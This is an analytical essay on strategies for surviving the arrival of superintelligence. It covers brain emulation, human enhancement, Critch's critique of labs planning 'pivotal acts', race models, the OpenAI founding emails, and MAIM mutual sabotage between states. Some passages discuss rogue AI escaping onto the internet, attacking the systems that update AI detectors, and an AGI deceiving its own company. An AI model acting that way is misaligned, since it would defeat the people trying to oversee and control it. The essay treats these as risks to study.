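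The tools are improving quickly. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists can record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons recalls that he found brain emulation absurd in 2023. At the time, the Wellcome Trust expected human proofreading of a wiring diagram of a mouse brain to cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. Software has since cut proofreading work by a factor of about 80, and Schons thinks the whole diagram might now take five years and $100 million. His optimistic dates for working emulations are the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, though he puts a margin of 20 to 50 years on the latter.

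Even that forecast is for an emulation of a generic person, without any particular researcher's memories or expertise, because Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, helps run a competition with an eventual $100,000 prize for the first true demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from a preserved brain.

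Speed is another problem. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs. The team had to guess how the neurons were connected, and included far too few connections. The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed. Arbital's copies would have to run 1.2 million times faster than that and be much more detailed.

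*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates that one copy would need 10,000 to 40,000 standard AI chips of the H100 class and could run at up to about five times natural speed. The author used an AI model for many of the calculations and calls them rough. Speed is limited because the program updates the neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any starts the next. At five times natural speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, and the calculation takes about 11 of them. At 10,000 times, each step would last ten billionths of a second. Light travels only three metres in that time, so signals couldn't cross a data centre fast enough, and adding chips wouldn't help. Arbital's AI would have to invent a much more compact kind of computer, as the mention of molecular machinery suggests.

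On present chips, fifty copies running at five times natural speed would do 250 researcher-years of work per calendar year, 1/2,000 of Arbital's figure. By the post's central estimate, the copies would need a million chips.

The post also expects the work to take about six months after AGI arrives if everything works the first time, but more realistically over a year. Superintelligent help can't make tissue set or neurons mature much faster, and a careful team would practise on mice first, so careless rivals may have caught up by the time it finishes.

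They may also be poor copies. Most existing models keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they can't form lasting memories. Nobody knows in enough detail how these connections change over hours and days, and drugs, hormones and sleep all affect the process. A copy with slightly wrong rules for these changes might begin as the right person and drift, or be "effectively drunk or insane" from the start. A short test wouldn't reveal slow drift, and at five times natural speed, observing fifty years of a copy's life would take ten years. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a volunteer has to accept these risks in advance.

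If the copies are as slow, expensive and late as these estimates suggest, they can't delay catastrophe, and someone else has to delay it until they are built. According to the post, the case for emulation is therefore strongest in a world that has already halted AI development. The post also calculates how much early research would help in that world. Suppose the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month and the copies take *T* months to build. Having them Δ months sooner matters if the halt would have survived to month *T* and collapsed within the next Δ months, which has a probability of about *h*Δe^(−*hT*). This probability is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). By the post's guess, spending $100 million before AGI would save 0.3 of 12 months, which would raise the chance of having the copies before the halt collapses by at most 0.9 percentage points.

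### Making people smarter instead

MIRI's leaders now propose a slower way to get better researchers. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports a long international halt but concedes that it can't be permanent, because researchers would eventually find cheaper ways to build AI or someone would evade the ban. It proposes using the intervening decades to raise human intelligence through biotechnology.

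The authors want people so smart that they would never predict an engineering project will finish on time and under budget unless it will, and would reject a false scientific theory even if everyone around them believed it. The authors think ordinary science depends too heavily on trial and error to manage superintelligence, because there may be no chance to recover from the first serious error. People with much better judgement might have a chance of getting it right the first time.

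The proposal avoids several difficulties with uploading. Nobody has to die in a scanner or trust an AI to build one, and the new researchers would live among other people at the same speed as everyone else. However, *If Anyone Builds It* offers no evidence for its claim that the technology is already becoming available, or for how large an improvement it could produce. If the method works on embryos, the first researchers will need about 25 years to grow up and train after the method is developed. Someone conceived in 2030 would be ready in about 2056, several years after Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 28% chance of lasting 25 years.

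Cederborg's argument also applies here, since his story begins with enhanced people whose values have changed without anyone noticing. Enhancement would at least be slow enough for others to notice and object. *If Anyone Builds It* describes enhancement as posing no serious risk to the world. That seems too confident, because if the halt collapsed after the enhanced people had grown up, some of them might use their talents to build a superintelligence sooner.

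## A laboratory that plans to shut down its rivals

A group that wants to carry out a pivotal act will probably spend years planning it, hiring people and building the AI. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that the planning alone could do more harm than the act would do good. He imagined a company that intends to use its AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force.

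Critch defines force broadly, as anything that violates or threatens to violate private property or the norms of public communication, even if it injures no one. The company might wipe its competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or flood the media with machine-written campaigns until the law shuts those competitors down. It might also show them what its AI can do and threaten them unless they stop.

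He had heard dozens of people argue for something like this. Some were joking or half joking when they said a laboratory should melt the world's chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but at least a dozen stood by the idea when he pressed them. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to agree.

### Harm before the act

The company would have to recruit people who at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects these recruits to distrust other institutions, which will then stop wanting to work with them. This would hurt a company that cares about safety, because it may need other laboratories to share what they learn about alignment, and governments to believe its warnings.

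Critch expects distrust inside the company as well. The first few members may know and trust each other, but as the company grows, people will leave for other laboratories and arrive from them. When a new employee questions the plan, colleagues may wonder whether they have hired someone who will betray it. In a sequel that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he considered the problem from the chief executive's point of view. Employees willing to invade a competitor's property for what they see as the greater good might one day sneak out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their own employer.

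If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will have waited years to use it. They will worry that if they delay, competitors will shut them down or prepare defences. Critch thinks it will be hard to stop such a team from acting rashly, and this is when the company most needs to check whether its AI is aligned.

Employees who move to rival laboratories will take news of the plan with them. The rivals stand to lose any say over the future, including the chance to try their own ideas about alignment. They may also fear for their lives, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong. Critch expects the rivalry and the fear to make them more desperate and less careful, and some may hurry to carry out pivotal acts of their own.

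Critch doesn't test these predictions against any real organisation. Armies and intelligence agencies plan hostile acts for decades without collapsing, though they have legal authority and their officers can't usually take better-paid jobs with the other side. A company could limit leaks and fear by telling only a handful of people about the plan, but then fewer people could notice a mistake.

A reader of the sequel thought the company's original intentions would hardly matter. Once it had an aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI would persuade a belligerent company to drop a bad act or a timid one to carry out a good act. Rivals could foresee this, so they would have no extra reason to race. This holds only if rivals believe that the company's AI is aligned and that the company will listen to it. A company in a hurry is also less likely to build an aligned AGI.

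### Why it has to be the laboratory

Critch keeps hearing an argument with much the same premises as the one Yudkowsky gave Ngo. The premises are that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

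Critch accepts both premises, except that he would write "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". With that change, the second premise implies that somebody has to stop the other projects, but not that the first group has to do it or has to use its AGI. The group will probably develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate everyone.

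Another reader also questioned the second premise. He suggested that a safe AI might protect people from unsafe ones by producing vaccines, deterring attacks or arranging compromises, so the other projects might not have to stop. He later conceded that less cautious projects might overtake a careful one, because it spends time and money on safety.

The more damaging reply was that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who talk about pivotal acts usually have in mind a world like the present one, in which they worry about AGI and most organisations don't. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive acts is harmful, but said that supporters of such acts had already considered outside help and expected it to fail.

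This seems right about many of them. Critch has found a gap in their argument, and they can fill it only with a political forecast that outsiders won't act in time. They must also assume that the company's own attempt has a better chance.

Readers of the post on another forum tested the forecast against gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. One reader pointed out that governments had not banned it, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of regulatory proposals. A ban on AI would be harder, because people already know what a plague is and companies have much less money at stake in making one. Yudkowsky suggested that Critch get gain-of-function research banned before talking about the much harder case of AI.

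Critch answered that they were judging the act as if it came out of nowhere, without the fear and panic that would precede it. The reader who had raised the example replied that the question was whether a company is more likely to succeed by acting alone or with others. He thought acting alone was better by orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how rivals would react, but he didn't say how he reached this estimate. Later he admitted that the past year's events had counted slightly against his view, since governments had moved a little closer to restricting AI research, though they still hadn't banned it.

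### Emergency tools and an immune system

Critch thinks humanity should develop machines that can destroy computers in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. His example is a device that disables electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse. He would much rather see people use this than bombs or mass brainwashing. But he doesn't want AGI companies to be the ones planning to build it. Most people accept that firefighters may break down a door, but would feel differently if a property developer claimed the same right over a competitor's building. Having an AGI direct a raid on a rival would add another danger, because the AGI might be deceiving the company.

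Governments would be more natural owners of such tools, though they might use them on each other's AI projects, which has its own dangers. Critch prefers what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions achieve a similarly large improvement through many steps. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in their own territories.

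He thinks the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, because nobody would have to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains, and the participants wouldn't constantly alarm everyone else. He admits that it involves many hard coordination problems that humanity may not solve. He also asks readers to assume that the finished system would be enough.

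Yudkowsky asked how secure "way more secure" was in Critch's proposal, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He also asked whether the plan would involve drones that kill uncooperative leaders, and who would control them. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder because it was vaguer, and that nobody could tell whether it really was milder until Critch filled in the details.

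Some of the details are indeed alarming. A commenter who works on hardware and software systems believed that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need a conventional warhead, so shutting down a suspicious computer might mean launching a missile at it. If the computer was in China or Russia and the emitter was in the United States, a false alarm could be very dangerous. In reply, another commenter described a difficulty with detection:

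- If the detector is imprecise and quick to fire, it will shut down ordinary computers.
- If it is imprecise and slow to fire, it will miss a rogue AI.
- If it is precise and its builders never update it, they have to solve a very hard problem permanently, without testing their solution on newer AI.
- If it is precise because they keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the people and systems that supply the updates.

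The first commenter had suggested that a person review each alarm before anything fires. This would catch some mistakes but also give a real rogue AI more time.

Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the force, but it matters who has agreed to its use. A country that installs emitters at home, under its own laws, can remove them, which it couldn't do if a foreign company's AI had put them there. Countries that refuse are a harder problem, and Critch doesn't explain what should happen to them. But Yudkowsky has never disclosed the pivotal act he prefers, so his own proposal doesn't meet the standard he applies to Critch's.

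Bensinger, who argued with Kulveit under the same post, pointed out that a cautious choice can be less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to be followed by one. When American regulators blocked COVID tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but he thought the lack of testing did far more harm. He worried that extra steps and committees would similarly slow down the most careful AGI project, and that a careless one would destroy the world in the meantime. He welcomed slowing the whole field today, but didn't want to slow one project while it was aligning and deploying its AGI.

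His objection to stigma follows from this. Its cost will be highest if humanity turns out to need a pivotal act, because somebody will then have to improvise at the last minute what others could have spent decades examining. Suppose the chance that humanity needs an act is *q*. If stigma lowers the chance of survival by *a* points when an act is needed, and raises it by *b* points when it isn't, the stigma is worthwhile only if

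(1 − *q*)*b* > *qa*

At Bensinger's illustrative 10%, a stigma that loses 18 points in the first case has to gain more than 2 points in the second to help overall. At 2%, the bottom of Kulveit's range, about 0.4 points would be enough. If Critch is right about racing and fear, a gain of 2 points is quite possible, so Bensinger's argument doesn't settle the matter. But most of the harms Critch describes come from companies preparing for an act. People could condemn those preparations and still let researchers discuss openly when an act might be necessary, which would give Bensinger and Critch most of what each wants.

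### When one mistaken group is enough

A company that means well and thinks carefully can still be wrong, and the danger grows with the number of companies that can act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action without the others' consent, and each judges its value separately. If the action is harmful and each agent has a chance *p* of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is

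1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five groups each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 41%. To reduce that to 10%, each group would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2%. Nobody in the model is selfish or generally optimistic, but the group with the most favourable estimate determines what happens, and that estimate tends to be too high.

Yudkowsky expects about five other groups to catch up with the leader within two years, so the example isn't far-fetched. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could shut down anyone else, but more may be able to if the technology spreads.

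The 41% figure assumes that laboratories make errors independently. But AI laboratories hire from the same pool and read the same papers, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always made them together, the chance of a bad act would fall to 10%, but no laboratory would object to it. The model also assumes that the action is equally good or bad whoever takes it, whereas the value of a pivotal act depends heavily on whose AI carries it out. A company would have to judge its own AI, and it is unlikely to do so impartially.

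Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, demand stronger evidence before acting, or accept the group's decision without changing their minds ("comply in action, defy in thought"). If the five groups obeyed a majority vote, three of them would have to make the same mistake to reach a bad decision, and the chance of one would fall from 41% to under 1%.

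Something like this has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and they kept to the suspension until they met at Asilomar in February 1975. Deciding who votes would be harder with AGI. If only groups capable of acting can vote, that excludes everyone who declined to build AGI because it seemed too dangerous, and nearly everyone who would have to live with the result.

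The same arithmetic can count against a pivotal process. When a good plan needs everybody's consent, one mistaken objector can stop it. If five governments each have a 10% chance of misjudging a good treaty as harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A process made of separate measures is less vulnerable if some of them still help when one country stays out.

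Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from mavericks. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. They suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. This bias would be stronger for acts that could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to remember the failures.

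Joseph Rotblat, another of their examples, acted because he distrusted a rival. He realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

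### Racing because a rival seems worse

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this motive "benevolent preemption". A developer believes its safety measures are better than its rival's and concludes it has a duty to get to AGI first. Tan, who works in applied finance, models the effect on a race between two players.

The first player to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is aligned, and the winner takes a prize worth *V*. Otherwise disaster strikes and each player loses *D*, whether or not it deployed anything. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

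- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The advantage of leading is the difference between the two payoffs, *πV* − *I*. *D* appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out. The players will therefore prefer to lead whenever the prize *V* is worth more than *I*/*π*, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, suppose deploying lowers a player's payoff by 1, a disaster would lower each player's payoff by 100, and the AI has a 90% chance of being aligned. Deploying is worth the risk in itself only if the prize exceeds about 12.2, but each player would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 1.1. Between these values, a player will deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the disaster gets worse.

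Now suppose each player thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being aligned and its rival's has an 80% chance. Leading then has an extra advantage, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equal to *D* times the difference between those chances, or 10 here. A player who did not care about the prize would still go first, because it expects to lose 11 by leading and 20 by following. At most one player can be right that its AI is safer, but the belief makes both hurry. The more a developer fears catastrophe, the stronger this motive becomes.

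Tan's model also helps explain why Critch expects racing. If the loser can expect a share *S* of the prize, the players prefer to go first only when the prize exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). With a 40% share, that threshold is five times as high as with no share. A company that plans to close its rivals is in effect telling them that their share will be zero. A credible promise to split the prize equally would remove the incentive to be first, at least if both players thought their AIs equally safe.

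Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race. It might convince developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the catastrophe would still cancel out of their calculations, and developers who think they are safer than their rivals would hurry more. He expects such a warning to help only if it leads players and regulators to change the payoffs, for instance by making a developer forfeit money for deploying an AI without a safety certificate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that frightening demonstrations will make laboratories restrain themselves, but less so for Critch, who wants to show such demonstrations to outsiders.

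The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway. Suppose instead that holding back gives an even chance that nobody deploys for now, and count that outcome as zero. With both AIs at 90%, waiting then has an expected loss of 5 instead of 10, so the size of the disaster affects the decision again, and a player will deploy only if the prize exceeds about 6.7, not 1.1. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already started. He contrasts his model with a two-player RAND game in which both sides choose before the race starts and mutual restraint can be stable.

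*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise points out that there is no urgent need to race if no other actor is racing or likely to. Losing is also much less frightening if AGI doesn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Another limitation of Tan's model is that its thresholds compare the payoffs at a single moment. Tan assumes that alignment improves with research time, but the thresholds leave out what the players would gain by using more time to make the AI safer.

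The founding of OpenAI illustrates this motive. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman expected somebody to build AI whatever he did, and he thought it mattered who, which closely matches Tan's assumptions. He and Musk co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. The following February, The Decoder reports, Musk wrote to his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

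The founders soon came to distrust one another too. In an email quoted by Futurism, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Altman testified in court in May 2026 that the founders had created the company partly because they believed no one person should control AGI, and that Musk had wanted total control at the start (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

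These documents became public through a lawsuit, and both men had reasons to present their motives favorably. According to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026), lawyers for OpenAI and its co-defendants argued that safety had not been a priority for Musk. The emails from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence of the founders' motives because they wrote them years before the dispute. The emails show that the founders entered a race because they distrusted the leader, but the founders don't propose using AGI to shut Google down in any of them.

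Musk backed OpenAI to keep one company from dominating AI, but he has since said that the plan backfired. In an interview with *The Economist*, reported in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he said that founding OpenAI had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow down, as had the later split that produced Anthropic. He now owns a competitor to both companies, so he isn't a neutral judge, and nobody can know how fast Google would have moved without them.

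## States that sabotage each other's AI projects

Musk and Altman founded a competitor because they feared Google, but a government that fears a rival's AI could attack it instead. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, each state threatens to disable any rival project that seems about to win dominance through AI. If every state believes the threat, none tries to win dominance this way, and the most dangerous AI development slows down.

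The threat comes from the same fear that Critch expected to make companies race. An AI that could carry out a pivotal act for one country could also disarm that country's rivals, and the rivals can't know beforehand which it will do. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that Russia, for example, would take no comfort in American assurances of peaceful intent. Under MAIM, a frightened state can hold the leader back instead of having to overtake it, and since the leader can do the same to that state, both have to slow down.

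Tan shows why this could matter. In his model of a race, waiting doesn't save a player from the disaster. In a nuclear standoff it does, and a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

where *I* is the cost of striking, *D* is the loss from a nuclear war and *π* is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to exceed about 12 when the strike has a 90% chance of working, and 910 when it has a 10% chance. Tan thinks an AGI race offers no such protection, because the loser would have no way to retaliate. MAIM tries to get around this by moving the blow forward, to a time when the leader's project is still vulnerable.

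### From detection to stopping

The proposal involves roughly these steps:

1. Intelligence agencies watch a rival's large data centres and research staff. Inspections might later supplement the spying.
2. The government decides whether a project is a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research entirely by themselves and might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.
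3. It warns the rival that continuing will bring sabotage.
4. If the rival continues anyway, the government climbs a ladder from covert disruption through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI facilities. At the top, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each rung gives the rival a chance to back down.
5. The rival stops, and the two sides find some way to confirm that it has.

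Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening retaliation. A state that disables a project before it succeeds doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, or even to admit what it did. Their aim is also more modest than permanent peace, since they hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with agreed verification.

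It is not always clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney raised this question in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* in April 2025, and a defender of the MAIM paper conceded in the comments that the paper could have been clearer. In his view, it forecasts that states will be able and willing to cripple each other's projects, and recommends that they keep things that way as technology changes. However, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, CAIS Action Fund, describes the paper as "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. The distinction matters because a forecast that states will attack each other's data centres could be correct even if encouraging them to do so would be a bad idea.

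### Drawing a line that both sides can see

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and they think MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For example, nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a missile in flight, but MAIM has no equivalent. If a laboratory automates a little more of its research each month, no single month's progress seems to justify an attack.

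Full automation of AI research is a reasonably clear line, but it comes late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line leaves almost no distance between permitted work, such as AI that writes software, and a decisive strategic advantage. The step from one to the other might also be too quick for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

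Suppose the recursion takes six months. If a government needs two months to notice, one to convince its own leaders and two to try milder measures, it has a month left. If the recursion takes three weeks, the government has no time for milder measures and must choose between a very large attack and none. A state that expects a recursion that fast will want to attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

An earlier line would be hard to monitor. MIRI points out that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a model built for programming will probably also be good at AI research. Developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training. A foreign spy would have to judge all this from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI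 finds this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect without those inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about precision, but the example doesn't help much with detection. Everybody would notice if the grid went down, whereas a government might not notice that a laboratory had replaced its last few human researchers with AI.

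MIRI would rather set the limit at a much earlier stage, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to see and interrupt. But a state that gives up large concentrations of chips also gives up many of the ordinary benefits of AI, so both sides would sacrifice far more than under a ban on recursion.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently easy targets. A leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but this would take time and money it would otherwise spend on getting ahead.

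MIRI accepts that sabotage could slow an AI project but doubts that it could do more. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if somebody corrupts a run. An attack on hardware would have to reach many kinds of machine in many places before anyone switched them off. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides progressed more slowly, but even cyberwarfare and missile strikes never stopped AI development altogether.

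Sabotage may also become harder over time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether each side would close the security holes its rival had used until none were left. *Against racing to AGI* adds that well-funded projects could use large numbers of AIs to fix their own security flaws. If that succeeded, missiles might be the only threat left. Better algorithms and chips would also reduce the need for huge data centres, making the targets smaller and easier to hide. The paper concludes that deterrence might slow AI development for a while, but is unlikely to halt it permanently.

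The threat of a delay may not be enough to deter a state from pursuing its AI programme. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. That seems slightly too strong, because a state that halts can put its data centres to other uses, while a state that continues may lose them to missile strikes. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent security, or expects a rival to use it for conquest, would probably accept the loss of some data centres.

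Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against such a government. It would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it hardened its facilities and refused all inspection, other governments would know what it was doing and could consider their next steps. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM can cause delay, but a much weaker argument that it prevents attacks, since it concerns what happens after deterrence has failed.

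### When the threat itself is dangerous

A state that plans to sabotage its rival has to consider how the rival will respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. The United States could also reject MAIM by hardening and hiding its projects and promising massive retaliation for any attack on them. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but they aren't convinced it is riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

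Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states will spy on each other, misjudge what they see and consider attacking, whether or not anyone calls this MAIM. They think that discussing red lines and setting out an escalation ladder in advance should make states less likely to start with a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge by Rehman and his colleagues that the threat is "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor, and that norms will change as governments come to understand this.

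They are right that the fear exists without MAIM, but their advice would also change what states do. Each government would have to leave its most valuable technology exposed to its main enemy and treat attempts to protect such technology as hostile, even though a government might have innocent reasons for better security. Barnett and Scher point out that the arrangement needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a dangerous model but weak enough to let a rival state spy on it and sabotage it. It may not be possible to meet both requirements.

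*Against racing to AGI* describes how a mistake could happen. One side begins to hide its projects, and the other wrongly concludes that a data centre is training the most advanced system so far. The second side can no longer reach the computers covertly, so it considers missiles. Both sides also have to believe in MAIM before it can restrain them. A leader who has never thought of AI training as a provocation may treat the first act of sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

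Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, uses the proposal as an example of hype about military AI. If it is hype, and superintelligence wouldn't give anyone such dominance, the case for sabotage mostly disappears. War would still be a danger, because a government could start one if it merely believed that its rival was about to become invincible.

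Other proposals try to reduce the fear directly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how American policymakers could convince adversaries that the United States would not dominate them even if it could. Such assurances could help even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that nobody would fully believe them. Suppose a government would go to war if it put the chance of domination above 40%. Assurances that lowered its estimate from 50% to 35% would prevent the war.

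Two of Rehman's co-authors have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make AI infrastructure more resilient so that attacking it looks less worthwhile, which is nearly the opposite of keeping it vulnerable. This would protect American progress better than MAIM would, and so would buy less time.

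### MIRI's "threat of sabotage" scenario

Barnett and Scher, who work on governance at MIRI, treat mutual sabotage as one of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They are unsure how likely or stable it is. They think its stability depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing, whether it can interfere, and the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Other states have to detect and stop a violation within that time.

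Governments could improve all three. The Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over each other's territory to check on military activity, and a similar agreement might cover data centres. To lengthen the breakout time, states could dismantle some of their AI infrastructure, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. An AI that can automate research could make the breakout time very short even with few chips, so states might even have to delete their most capable models, though nobody has a good way to verify that a rival has deleted every copy.

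With enough of these changes, the arrangement would resemble the agreed international halt that Barnett and Scher prefer. They rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as middling, and rate both as low under a halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low ones apply only if states manage to agree on a halt. But they identify a problem that better spying can't solve. Even if the United States and China somehow promised never to dominate each other, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

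### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have never openly fought over superintelligence, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. For years many people cited the raid as proof that force can stop a country from getting nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer re-examined the case in 2011, using Iraqi sources that earlier historians had lacked. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no real weapons programme before the raid. Saddam Hussein secretly started one afterwards. Without the reactor, his scientists had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and they were very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. War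 in 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

So the raid delayed one route to a bomb but probably sped up Saddam's decision to build one. A study of a single country can't show what he would have decided without the raid, and he might well have wanted a bomb anyway. The secrecy is still a problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects.

The second case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. MIRI puts that at about 11% of the centrifuges the worm could have affected.

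Estimates of the time lost vary widely. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that internal American estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka compared the claims with international inspectors' records of how many centrifuges were running and how much uranium they enriched. She concluded that the worm had not been very effective and might even have helped Iran in the long run. Iran's enrichment did grow after the attack, but inspection records can't show whether it would have grown faster without it.

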